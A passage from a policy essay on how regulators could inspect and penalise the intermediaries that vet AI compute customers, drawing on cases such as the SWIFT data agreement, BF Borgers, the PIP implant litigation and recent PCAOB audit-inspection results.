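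Under this procedure, the inspector copies pages only from deficient files, so less customer information leaves the room when the intermediary does its work well. If the fault is a missing page, the inspector would copy only the file's list of contents.

Customers will want someone to check the notes for names before the notes leave the site. The intermediary could also strike out findings if it did this check, so an officer of the inspection body who has not worked on the case should do it instead. That officer should delete names and exact chip counts but keep the original notebook in a safe.

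### Requests that nobody can check

Sometimes a regulator will want more than an entry number. If an inspector finds signs that a cleared customer belongs to a restricted company, the regulator may ask for the customer's name to investigate. The customer then needs someone with enough detail to judge whether the request is justified.

SWIFT is a company that carries payment messages between banks. Under a 2010 agreement between the European Union and the United States, it transfers some of these messages to the US Treasury, which searches them for evidence of terrorist financing. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each American request complies with the agreement. Europol's supervisory body inspected these checks and published its findings in March 2011.

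The supervisory body found that all four requests it examined were abstract and asked for broad types of data, according to EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review*. The European Citizen (2012), a blog, summarises the report as finding that this made proper verification impossible. American officials had also given Europol information orally, which influenced its decisions but which the supervisory body could not review. The blog adds that Europol was hardly an impartial checker, since it could gain leads from the same data.

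As further safeguards under the agreement, overseers reviewed the Treasury's searches and the company supplying the data employed a full-time auditor. An EU team spoke to both for a review that the European Commission (2012) published, but it did not use log files to make its own checks. The team therefore relied largely on what the people running and overseeing the programme told it. A compute regulator would be in the same position if it interviewed the lax intermediary without opening its files.

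Europol's checks improved. In February 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, examined the six most recent requests (EDPS, 2019). It found that Europol "manages well" the verification and considers information beyond the request itself, according to Statewatch's *Report on the inspection of Europol's compliance with Article 4*.

A compute regulator can avoid the early failure by requiring specific written requests. For example, a request might read, "According to the attestation for entry 1,108, the sole shareholder holds the shares for himself. The inspector's notes for 4 March describe payments from a Shenzhen company. We need the customer's name to trace them." An overseer can compare this request with the inspector's notebook and the attestation, but would have nothing to compare with "We need the files of several Southeast Asian customers for compliance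 purposes." If an official adds something by phone, the overseer should write it down and have the official sign it.

The overseer should not work for an agency that could use the files. A retired judge would probably be a better choice than someone from the police or the trade ministry. The overseer should be able to refuse a request, rather than only comment on it afterwards.

An inspector with complete access has the same trouble if a vetter's file says only that "ownership appears satisfactory".

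### When the two sides disagree

The intermediary might argue that a page is outside the inspector's remit or contains a lawyer's confidential advice to the customer. If the inspector can't see the page until they agree, the intermediary can withhold it by prolonging the dispute.

The Convention limits this with deadlines. If the host rejects the boundary that the accusing state has drawn around the site, it has 24 hours to propose another that includes the whole of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors arrive at the host's boundary, that boundary applies. The host cannot use its boundary to hide the suspicious building, because it must still give access inside the original one within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors get, and the inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless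 the host agrees to extend it.

For compute, a cleared arbitrator could read the disputed page within three working days and decide whether the inspector sees all of it, part of it, or only the answer to a single question. This protects the customer because only one extra person reads the page. If the intermediary doesn't produce the page in time, the file should fail. Where the customer rents more than, say, 1,000 chips, the provider should also suspend the clearance until the matter is settled.

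The intermediary might stall over a customer it dislikes, or one that is behind on its fees, knowing that the customer would lose its chips. So the customer should also be able to give the arbitrator its own copy of the document directly.

### What the regulator is told

As with re-checks, the regulator needs only the entry number and a result for each claim in the attestation, plus an account of how much the inspector could see. Under the Convention, the inspection report must assess the access and cooperation the host granted, and how far these allowed the inspectors to do their job.

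Suppose an inspector of the careful intermediary reads 54 of 60 files in full and finds three with too little evidence, but cannot open the other six because they are in dispute. A report covering only those 54 would give a deficiency rate of 5.6%. If all six closed files were also deficient, the rate would be 15%. The regulator should get both figures, and if the gap stays wide, it should ask why so many files are in dispute.

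Under the Convention, the host receives a draft report within 20 days and can identify confidential information, unrelated to chemical weapons, that it does not want circulated. The inspectors' organisation decides whether to accept the changes. A compute intermediary could also have the right to request deletions, but no veto.

Competent inspectors with good access may still find worrying problems. In its 2020 report, the Huawei board found no major concern about the centre's independence but gave only limited assurance that the long-term security risks in Huawei's equipment were under control, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. A compute regulator should ask its inspectors to judge both how freely they could work and how well the intermediary vets its customers.

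### Does this bring the privacy problem back?

A customer that accepted an intermediary to keep outsiders away from its files could fairly object when the regulator sends inspectors to read them. If inspectors could open any file at any time and copy whatever they wanted, the intermediary would do little more than store files for the government.

The limits described above make the exposure much smaller. The intermediary's 13 or so vetters already read all 4,000 files. Inspectors read 60 of them, or 1.5%, and another 286 customers are re-checked. A typical customer therefore has about a one in twelve chance each year of having its details seen by someone other than the vetters. Even then, the government would hold a copy only if the file showed a fault, and it would need a court's permission to read that copy.

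This reassures the largest customers much less. The regulator has good reason to re-check all 20 of the biggest every year, and their plans are the ones that rivals and foreign governments would most like to see. The scheme controls who reads their files and what those readers may do with them, but these customers can't realistically expect that only the intermediary will see the files. Some will find that inadequate and rent elsewhere. A regulator could limit how many people see a large customer's files by using the same small team each year, though a team that stays too long may become friendly with the intermediary.

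Legal limits can also fail to keep the amount of data small. In 2013 Europol's supervisory body described a "clear tension" between narrow requests and the nature of the bank-data programme, which transferred massive data sets about people who were mostly not suspects. It considered balancing the two a matter for legislators, according to Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*. A later inspection report, quoted in Statewatch's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement*, still described a "massive, regular, data transfer".

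A compute law should therefore cap the number of files inspectors may open each year and require the regulator to publish how many they opened. It should also bar other agencies, such as the tax authority, from using anything the inspectors learn. If the regulator needs more files because an intermediary looks corrupt, the overseer can approve a larger number for that intermediary alone.

Foreign customers have a stronger objection, because the country that writes these limits can also repeal them. Using inspectors from a third country helps only while the regulator cannot obtain the files. A customer in Singapore might accept American rules more readily if its file stayed in Singapore, where an American agency could not seize it even after the law changed.

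## Liability for false attestations and rewards for reporting them

An inspector's finding that an attestation is false will change an intermediary's behaviour only if the intermediary loses something by it. A penalty can deter cheating only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating.

### The price of a sold clearance

Suppose the corrupt intermediary earns $250,000 for each clearance it sells. If the regulator re-checks a random 286 of the intermediary's 3,932 clearances, each has a 7.3% chance of being checked. The penalty must therefore exceed about $3.4 million ($250,000 ÷ 0.073) to deter a sale. If reports from insiders raise the chance of detection to 30%, a penalty of about $0.83 million is enough.

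These figures assume that every sold clearance in the sample leads to punishment, but the re-checkers may miss some, and a court may not accept that anyone took money. If the re-checkers recognise 60% of sold clearances and the regulator can prove half of those cases, the chance of punishment falls to 2.2%, and the penalty has to exceed $11 million.

Detecting one sold clearance can expose others, because investigators can then examine the seller's other decisions and bank records. A year's re-checks have a 26% chance of including at least one of the four sold clearances, which earned $1 million in total. If detecting one exposes all four, a total penalty of about $3.8 million is enough to make selling them unprofitable on average.

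The same $3.8 million fine would not deter an intermediary from selling eight false attestations. It would earn $2 million and, with a 45% chance of detection, pay only about $1.7 million in fines on average. A fixed maximum fine therefore favours whoever sells the most. A fine of $3.5 million plus the return of every bribe would avoid this, whatever the number sold.

If vetting costs $300 per customer, an intermediary with 4,000 customers saves $600,000 a year by doing half the work. Inspectors will almost certainly notice when they read the files, so a penalty a little above $600,000 is enough to deter this if they come every year. If they come every three years, the penalty has to exceed $1.8 million.

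Actual penalties can be smaller than the savings from skipping reviews. TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal and stated that it recertified the holders every year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 (FTC announcement of the complaint). TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). That is less than $200 per review allegedly skipped. If each review cost $300, as in the running example, skipping 1,000 would have saved $300,000, which would have been profitable even if TRUSTe were certain to be caught.

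The bad publicity may have hurt TRUSTe more, since its business depended on trust. The company also had to file detailed reports on some of its practices, and the final order (FTC, 2015) forbids it to misrepresent how it certifies companies.

The case was simple to bring because TRUSTe had made a specific promise, and a missing review was enough to make it false. The complaint did not need to show that any website had mishandled data. A regulator could likewise pursue the lax intermediary for claiming registry searches it never made.

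### When the firm cannot pay

A small firm cannot pay more than it owns. If the corrupt intermediary has assets of $1 million, a $3.4 million fine deters it no more than a $1 million fine. At a 7.3% chance of detection, its expected loss is $73,000, much less than the bribe.

The regulator could require a bond before it appoints an intermediary. The intermediary might deposit $3.5 million with a court, which would keep the money if it found that the intermediary had sold a clearance. If borrowing that sum costs 5% a year, the bond adds $175,000 to the intermediary's annual costs, or about $44 per applicant. Or a bank or insurer could guarantee the payment and recover it from the intermediary, which would give the guarantor a reason to look into the intermediary's affairs. Either arrangement would keep out some honest small firms that cannot raise the money.

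Ordinary liability insurance can compensate people harmed by a careless vetter, but it usually excludes deliberate fraud. If an insurer did pay the fine and could not recover the money, the fine would lose most of its deterrent effect.

Personal penalties are needed as well, because an individual vetter may sell clearances and keep the money. Fining the firm gives it a reason to supervise her, but she may have left by the time it is fined. She has much more to lose if she must repay the bribe, is banned from vetting for life and may go to prison.

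The regulator can also remove the firm from its list of approved intermediaries. A firm that expects to make a profit of $400,000 a year for the next ten years would lose $4 million if removed. At a 7.3% chance of detection, the expected loss is $292,000, slightly more than the price of one sold clearance. This threat has little effect on an owner who is about to retire. It is also weak if the owner can start again under another name, so the ban has to apply to people as well as companies.

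### The clients of BF Borgers

Removing an intermediary can hurt its honest customers, as happened with the audit firm BF Borgers. The SEC (2024) found that Benjamin Borgers had the firm's staff copy working papers from earlier audits and change only the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work.

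The SEC's order covered filings from January 2021 to June 2023 by 369 clients. At least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that did not meet PCAOB standards. More than 500 filings included an audit report falsely stating that the audit met those standards. On 3 May 2024, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban on practising before the SEC. Neither admitted nor denied the findings.

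Warning signs had appeared years earlier. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in eight of the nine BF Borgers audits they reviewed in 2019, all ten in 2021 and all 11 in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar*. Those rates are very high, even for a sample weighted towards risky audits. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*, a law-firm article, reports that the firm grew from about 72 clients in 2017 to more than 170 in 2022 without a notable increase in staff. Comparing hours with workload, as suggested earlier for vetters, would have caught this.

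Detection was therefore fairly good, but the penalty came late. The two fines averaged about $9,300 for each of the 1,500 filings. Many of these were only quarterly reviews, which are cheaper than audits, but the firm may still have saved more than the fines by not doing the work. The ban was probably the heavier punishment.

The suspension was also the penalty that affected BF Borgers's clients, including Donald Trump's media company, which lost their auditor just as their quarterly reports were due. CFO Brew's *SEC creates special filing extension for clients of sham audit mill* (2024) reports that companies can normally get five extra days for a quarterly report, and that the SEC added another 25 because so few auditors were free to step in. The SEC (2024) also told the clients that a qualified new auditor had to audit every year presented in their future filings, including years that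 BF Borgers had already covered. The clients had to consider amending their old reports but did not automatically have to do so.

Some of the old accounts were wrong. Former BF Borgers clients were associated with 41 restatements in 2024, according to an Ideagen/Audit Analytics study summarised in *Restatements* (Jenkins, 2025). They accounted for most of the increase in restatements by all companies, from 434 in 2023 to 479. At most 11% of the 369 clients therefore restated that year. Others may have restated later or disappeared before a new auditor examined their accounts, but the figure suggests that many companies with worthless audits had acceptable accounts, just as most of the lax intermediary's customers are lawful.

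If a compute regulator banned the lax intermediary, it would have to decide what to do with the intermediary's 3,960 cleared customers. Suspending them all would punish 3,920 lawful customers, while suspending none would let 40 barred customers keep their access. Vetting them all again would take 13 people a year.

Vetting could sensibly start with the largest and riskiest customers. The 26 or so vetters at the other two intermediaries could check 200 such customers in under two weeks if they put other work aside. Everyone else could keep a temporary clearance until a vetter reached them. Customers should agree to this transfer of their files when they first apply, or the banned intermediary could cite confidentiality and refuse to hand the files over.

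The regulator also needs more than one intermediary. If there were only one, the regulator might tolerate bad work for years because a ban would leave every customer without a vetter, and the intermediary would know this.

### Careless, deceived or dishonest

The law also has to settle how much fault the regulator must prove. The four usual standards would affect the three intermediaries quite differently.

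| Standard | What the regulator must prove | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | The signer knew that the statement was false | The corrupt intermediary for the 4 clearances it sold, and the lax one for searches it knew it had not made |
| Reckless | The signer ignored an obvious risk that it was false | Also a manager who signs stacks of clearances without opening the files |
| Negligent | The signer took less care than a competent vetter would | Also a vetter who honestly thought that a quick look was enough |
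| Strict | The statement was false | Also the careful intermediary for the 8 customers who fooled it |

Strict liability is attractive because the regulator does not have to establish what anyone knew or intended. But a penalty large enough to deter bribery would ruin a careful intermediary. With eight false clearances, each with a 7.3% chance of detection and a $3.4 million penalty, it would lose an average of $2 million a year, compared with the $1.2 million it spends on vetting.

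Under a knowing standard, a vetter is safer the less she finds out. If an ownership chart looks odd, checking the registry might give her knowledge that she could later be punished for ignoring. A reckless standard removes most of this advantage, because she cannot escape liability by refusing to look.

The $3.5 million fine and the ban could apply to knowing or reckless falsehoods, with smaller fines for missing work regardless of intent. For example, the regulator might estimate the number of deficient files from a random sample and charge $500 for each. The careful intermediary, with too little evidence in 5% of its files, would owe about $100,000 a year. The lax one, with too little in 80%, would owe about $1.6 million, well above the $600,000 it saved. If the regulator waived the charge when six or fewer of 60 sampled files were deficient, the careful intermediary would pay in only about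 one year in 34.

The person who signs an attestation should be liable for what she claims to have done, and her firm should be liable for how it trains, pays and supervises her. Ruth Halloran, who signed clearance 2,317, could be liable for the missing Cayman Islands search. If her employer gave her two hours for a five-hour job, it should be liable for that.

Liability is harder to set for providers. A provider that follows the rules should be able to rely on a clearance, or there is little point in having one. But if it has no liability, it will favour whichever intermediary grants clearances most often. A reasonable rule would protect a provider unless it knew, or had obvious reason to suspect, that the clearance was false. A provider whose own sales staff had been negotiating with the Shenzhen parent of customer 1,108 could not then use Mr Tan's signed statement as a defence.

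Customers who lie should also be punished. Otherwise the intermediary is liable for frauds committed against it, while the customer applies again through a new company.

### TÜV Rheinland and the missing gel

Courts in Europe have disagreed about how much to blame a certifier who was deceived. European law required PIP, a French maker of breast implants, to have a private certifier approve its quality system before it could sell the implants with the CE mark, a declaration that a product meets EU rules. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

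From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a gel that its approved design did not allow, and it hid the gel during the certifier's yearly audits. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that month, so the certifier became the obvious defendant for women seeking compensation.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine the manufacturer's business records. But it must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a product may not comply. By itself, the ruling could give certifiers a reason to look at as little as possible, because they would then see fewer signs that require them to act.

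France's highest civil court relied on records that the auditors had already reviewed. Its judgment, *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023), states that PIP's purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. The court considered the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. The lower court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021) went further, stating that surprise visits would necessarily have exposed the deception.

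TÜV Rheinland's lawyers argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, separate the relevant implants from PIP's other products, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. They also argued that until late 2009 the implants had ruptured about as often as those of other manufacturers. These are fair points about a small discrepancy, but stocks and cancelled orders can't easily explain a year with no purchases at all, which an auditor could notice without an exact count.

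In 2023 the Cour de cassation quashed part of the appeal court's decision as contradictory. The appeal court had held the certifier responsible for CE marks from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the French courts had definitively confirmed the certifier's liability, but TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasised that the cases would return to an appeal court in Lyon. Rulings in January and June 2024 again held that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

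Unlike the French civil courts, German courts dismissed claims against TÜV Rheinland. The company's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 such decisions and reports that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. The company points out that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That does not contradict the French civil rulings, because a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

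The payments have been slow. In 2021 the Aix court confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 13,456 women, about €40 million in all, and rejected 6,205 others because their papers did not show that they had the certified model. In 2023 it awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555, according to lawyers quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, a court in Toulon ordered final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, EFE reported, citing their lawyer. He expects further rulings over the next two years.

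Compensation claims would be a poor way to discipline compute intermediaries. They depend on identifiable victims who can prove an injury, but a false clearance may harm a whole country without giving any particular person a claim. The regulator would need penalties fixed in advance by law and a faster procedure than a compensation claim. The law should also list the warning signs that require more work, such as an owner who cannot explain where his money came from, so that intermediaries know beforehand when their ordinary checks are not enough.

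### American laws on false statements

Three American laws already punish false attestations, though none of them was written for compute vetting.

The false-statements statute makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the federal government about something material, with up to five years in prison. It would apply to the four clearances the corrupt intermediary sold if the intermediary filed them with the Commerce Department. It is less certain to apply to a clearance that goes only to a data centre and its chip supplier, so a compute law should require the intermediary to send each attestation directly to the regulator. Prosecutors must also prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt, so they would have trouble using the statute against carelessness.

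The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and vouch for the controls behind them, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply risks up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if the certification is wilful. The head of an intermediary could likewise certify each year that the register is complete, that she has tested the vetting controls, and that she knows of no payment for a clearance. If she signed without testing the controls, the regulator could pursue her for the false certification without proving that she knew about a bribe.

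The False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money, has the most useful definition of knowledge. It counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, and it requires no proof of intent to defraud. Offenders pay three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The $13 million cybersecurity settlement with two defence contractors, mentioned earlier, was made under this act.

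The False Claims Act applies to claims for public money. It can reach a contractor that misreports its cybersecurity because the contractor also bills the government. A provider would normally pay for compute vetting itself, so the act would probably not cover a false clearance. If the government paid the intermediaries from a central fund, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors, each invoice for work that nobody did could become a false claim.

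The penalty per claim is five figures, so a lax intermediary with thousands of deficient files could in theory owe tens of millions of dollars, more than any such firm could pay. The threat might still produce a quick settlement, but it might also keep honest firms out of the business. Congress or another legislature would do better to write new penalties for compute vetting and borrow the act's definition of knowledge.

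### Rewarding people who know

Random re-checks will usually miss the four sold clearances, but a colleague may know which ones they are. She may have read the registry extract that named the Shenzhen parent, or noticed that an applicant's status changed from refused to cleared overnight.

Frauds often need the help of people who could report them. At BF Borgers, the staff who copied old working papers and changed the dates knew at least part of what was happening. TÜV Rheinland describes PIP's fraud as involving "all levels and departments" of the company. If that is right, many employees could have told the certifier about the gel, so knowing about a fraud is not enough to make people report it. They also need a safe way to report and some reason to take the risk.

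Several potential informers can make detection much more likely, even if each is unlikely to report. If three people know about a sold clearance and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Random re-checks raise the chance of detection to about 32%, which is enough to reduce the necessary penalty to under $0.8 million. A seller would respond by involving fewer people, but the regulator can make that harder by requiring a second vetter to approve every large clearance.

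Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and normally receives between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. If a court fined an intermediary $3.4 million, the same shares would be worth about $510,000 to $1 million. That could compensate an informer for a ruined career in a small industry, and it is more than a corrupt vetter could pay a colleague out of a $250,000 bribe. But if the intermediary can pay only $1 million, a 15% reward is $150,000, so the bond is also useful for guaranteeing the informer's share.

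Some abuse of rewards is predictable. An informer paid a percentage of the fine may wait to report until more clearances have been sold. The rules can reduce the share for anyone who reports more than, say, 60 days after learning the facts. A vetter might sell a clearance herself and then report the firm. The False Claims Act lets a court cut the award of someone who planned and started the fraud, and gives nothing to someone convicted of a crime for her part in it. Minor participants should still be eligible, since they often have the best evidence.

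Rivals and angry former employees may send in false reports. Checking these would take much less work than in most industries, because a tip can name entry numbers and a re-checker can vet a customer in about five hours. Even 100 false tips a year, each naming two entries, would take about 1,000 hours. A tip should lead only to a re-check, with no penalty until the new evidence confirms the report.

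This also helps to hide the informer. If a tip names two of vetter V03's clearances, the regulator can add 20 random ones and send all 22 to the re-checkers, who would not know which two the tip named or that there had been a tip. In an office of 13 people, colleagues might still guess who the informer was after a prosecution, so the informer also needs legal protection from dismissal and a reward large enough to live on while looking for work.

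Confidentiality agreements must not prevent this reporting. An intermediary can properly forbid staff to show a customer's ownership chart to a newspaper or a competitor, but it should not be able to forbid them to give the regulator's overseer an entry number and a description of the problem. The overseer can get the customer's name later through the same written procedure that inspectors use, so the informer never has to take a customer's papers home.

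### The temptation to refuse

Heavy penalties for wrong clearances could lead intermediaries to refuse lawful customers. Limiting the heaviest penalties to knowing or reckless falsehoods helps, but courts make mistakes, and intermediaries will take that risk into account.

Suppose a court wrongly treats one honest error in 20 as a lie. With a 7.3% chance of detection and a $3.4 million fine, each false clearance costs an honest intermediary about $12,500 on average. The careful intermediary's typical cleared customer has a 0.2% chance of being barred, so clearing it carries an expected penalty of $25. For a private company with a complicated but legal structure, the remaining chance might be 2%, which raises the expected penalty to $250.

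An intermediary that gets the same fee whatever it decides loses nothing by refusing a customer. It would refuse the complicated company to avoid the $250, and by the same logic it would refuse everyone. If it turned away 100 companies that each had a 2% risk, it would deny compute to about 98 lawful ones. Those would probably be mostly foreign or recently founded companies, which are the hardest to trace.

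Intermediaries therefore need to pay for wrong refusals too. A refused applicant could ask another intermediary to vet it without seeing the first decision, and if the second one accepts it, the first could pay the $300 cost. Refusing the company with the 2% risk would then cost the intermediary $294 on average, compared with $250 for clearing it, so the intermediary would clear it. With these figures, refusing would be cheaper only when the chance that an applicant is barred exceeds about 2.3%. This assumes that every wrongly refused applicant appeals and that the second vetter is right. Small customers may not bother to appeal, so the payment for wrongly refusing them would have to be higher than $300.

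The regulator can also let an intermediary refer a doubtful case, such as a Singapore company whose trust has beneficiaries in several countries, to a panel of two or three cleared experts. The panel could read the file and decide, and the intermediary would not be liable for the decision as long as it had given the panel everything it found. If the panel later learned that the intermediary had left out a registry extract, for example, the intermediary would lose this protection, and the omission would be evidence of a knowing falsehood. The intermediary should pay a fee for each referral, or it would send the panel every difficult file.

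## Checking that the inspector is still doing its job

Suppose inspectors find too little evidence in 48 of the lax intermediary's 60 sampled files one year, and in only 15 the next. Better vetting, more lenient inspectors or an easier sample could each explain the fall, but each would affect other measures differently.

| | The intermediary improved | The inspectors softened | The sample got easier |
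|---|---|---|---|
| Files with too little evidence, of 60 | Fall from 48 to 15 | Fall from 48 to 15 | Fall from 48 to 15 |
| Test customers cleared, of 20 | Fall from 10 towards 2 | Stay near 10 | Stay near 10 |
| Applicants refused, of 4,000 | Rise from 40 towards 72 | Stay near 40 | Stay near 40 |
| Deficiency rate among randomly drawn files | Falls | Falls | Stays near 80% |
| Second reader of the files that passed | Finds few faults | Finds many | Finds few |

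Financial audit has no test customers, which is one reason why people still disagree about the PCAOB's latest inspections.

### From 20% to 8% in a year

These are the numbers of inspected audits in which each of the four largest firms signed without enough evidence, from figures reported by Ho and Flook and Cohn:

| Inspection year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 |
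| EY | 22 of 59 | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 10 of 57 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| All four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

The rate for 2022 was also 26%.

The PCAOB went through upheaval between the 2024 and 2025 results. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, and Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) describes her as forced out. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members. Only George Botic, the acting chair, kept his seat. SEC chairman Paul Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors", according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Installs New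 Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that new administrations have replaced board members before.

The SEC also approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, with pay cuts of 52% for the chair and 42% for the other board members (Newsfile (2026)). Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the workforce would shrink too. The cut is very unlikely to have directly weakened the 2025 inspections, because it applied to the following year. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget* says the new budget is only 3.7% below estimated spending for 2025, which implies that the PCAOB was already spending about $24 million less than its budget allowed. In 2025, inspectors still read 256 audits at the four firms, one more than in 2024.

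The reports also came out late. All four firms' reports for 2024 were dated 26 February 2025, and the PCAOB posted them on 31 March with a staff analysis. The next set was dated 21 May 2026 for Deloitte and KPMG, 12 June for PwC and 22 July for EY. The PCAOB (2026) posted them together on 13 August.

### Odds of 1 in 14,000

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's Office of General Counsel for 12 years, argued in September on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that the fall is implausible. He puts the chance that random variation explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000 for the four firms and 1 in 6,000 for EY. Claude, an AI model, did the calculation and Kramer checked it, but the article doesn't show the working.

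The four firms had 70 deficient audits among the 511 inspected over the two years. If only luck had differed between the years, about 35 would be expected in each. The actual split was 50 and 20, and a standard test puts the probability of a split at least that uneven at about 1 in 19,000. For EY alone, the same test gives about 1 in 6,000. EY had the largest fall of the four, however, and the chance that at least one of four firms would fall that far by luck is closer to 1 in 1,500, which is still small.

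So luck is a poor explanation, but the odds do not help to choose between the others. They would be the same if EY's auditors had improved, if inspectors had let more errors pass, or if the PCAOB had picked easier audits. They were also calculated as if inspectors had drawn the audits at random in both years, although inspectors chose most of them for risk. The figure of 1 in 14,000 is not the chance that the improvement is real.

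Kramer has a second argument, from the trend. If the rate had continued along its line from 2022, it would have reached 17% in 2025, or 14% if the line starts in 2023. But a line through two or three points is a weak basis for a forecast, and the choice of starting year matters. The four firms' rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters, and Deloitte had two deficient audits out of 53 in 2020, a lower rate than in 2025. Over the longer period, 8% is low but not so far from where the firms had been. (Inspectors may have been gentler in 2020 too, so the older figures don't settle how good the audits were.)

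Kramer argues that if new board members had just needed time to learn the job, it would be odd for them to be ready to approve two reports in May but not EY's until July. He thinks it more likely that some firms used their right to challenge the draft reports, and that the board removed findings. The SEC could also have overturned some findings, but the PCAOB would then normally have posted a redacted report during the SEC's review, and none appeared. Logothetis and his chief of staff used to work for EY, as did the SEC's chief accountant, and neither agency has said whether they recused themselves. Kramer concedes that his theory is "one speculation on top of another", but he thinks it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to better auditing at four firms at once.

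A fall in enforcement gives his suspicion some support. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before. According to Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026), 84% of the year's actions and 98% of its penalties came before Williams left on 22 July. That leaves about six actions and $350,000 in penalties for the last five months. Staff may have hurried to finish cases before she left, which would explain some of the drop after July. Fewer punishments also don't necessarily mean that inspectors are overlooking more mistakes, although the same change in attitude could cause both.

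### The case that auditing improved

The rate was already falling under the old board. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) says the drop to 20% was partly due to changes at the larger firms, many of them made in 2023. Audit teams spent more of the week working together on site, junior staff got more training, and firms strengthened supervision and the national offices that advise on difficult questions. EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and training. Firms have an interest in such explanations, but the staff who inspected them in 2024 gave a similar one.

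Botic's remarks in September 2025 are stronger evidence. He told investors that the preliminary rate for the six largest firms was lower than in 2024, and told Thomson Reuters that the board could say so "with certainty". None of the new members took office until February 2026, so they cannot have produced the whole fall by deleting findings. But Botic did not say how far the rate had fallen, and his remarks are as consistent with a rate of 15% as with 8%. They also don't show whether inspectors were influenced by Congress considering abolishing the board while they were reviewing audits during part of 2025.

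The PCAOB's staff report of 22 October covers 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these rates:

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms inspected every year, outside the global networks | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the networks | 53% | 32% |
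| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Favouritism toward the PCAOB's most influential firms would not explain why the much smaller firms in the third row improved even more. General leniency would explain both improvements, but it should also have benefited the networks' foreign members, whose rate rose slightly. That comparison is rough, because inspectors visit most foreign firms only every three years and so see different firms each year. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still "working to identify the factors that produced these results".

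Inspections of brokerage audits give mixed evidence. PCAOB inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). A rate that high shows that the inspectors were still looking for faults. But Accounting Today notes that the largest firms accounted for most of that improvement too.

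Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, found significant faults in 34% of files in 2023, 24% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (CPAB, 2026). Audits can therefore improve quickly without a purge of the regulator, though Canada's improvement nearly stopped in the year the American improvement doubled. In the 2025 survey by IFIAR, the international group of audit regulators, 35% of inspected audits at members of the six largest networks had at least one finding, up from 34% (Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*). These regulators define findings differently, so their trends are more useful than their levels.

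On balance, the evidence probably favours some real improvement, and leaves the size of it open.

### Records that would settle it

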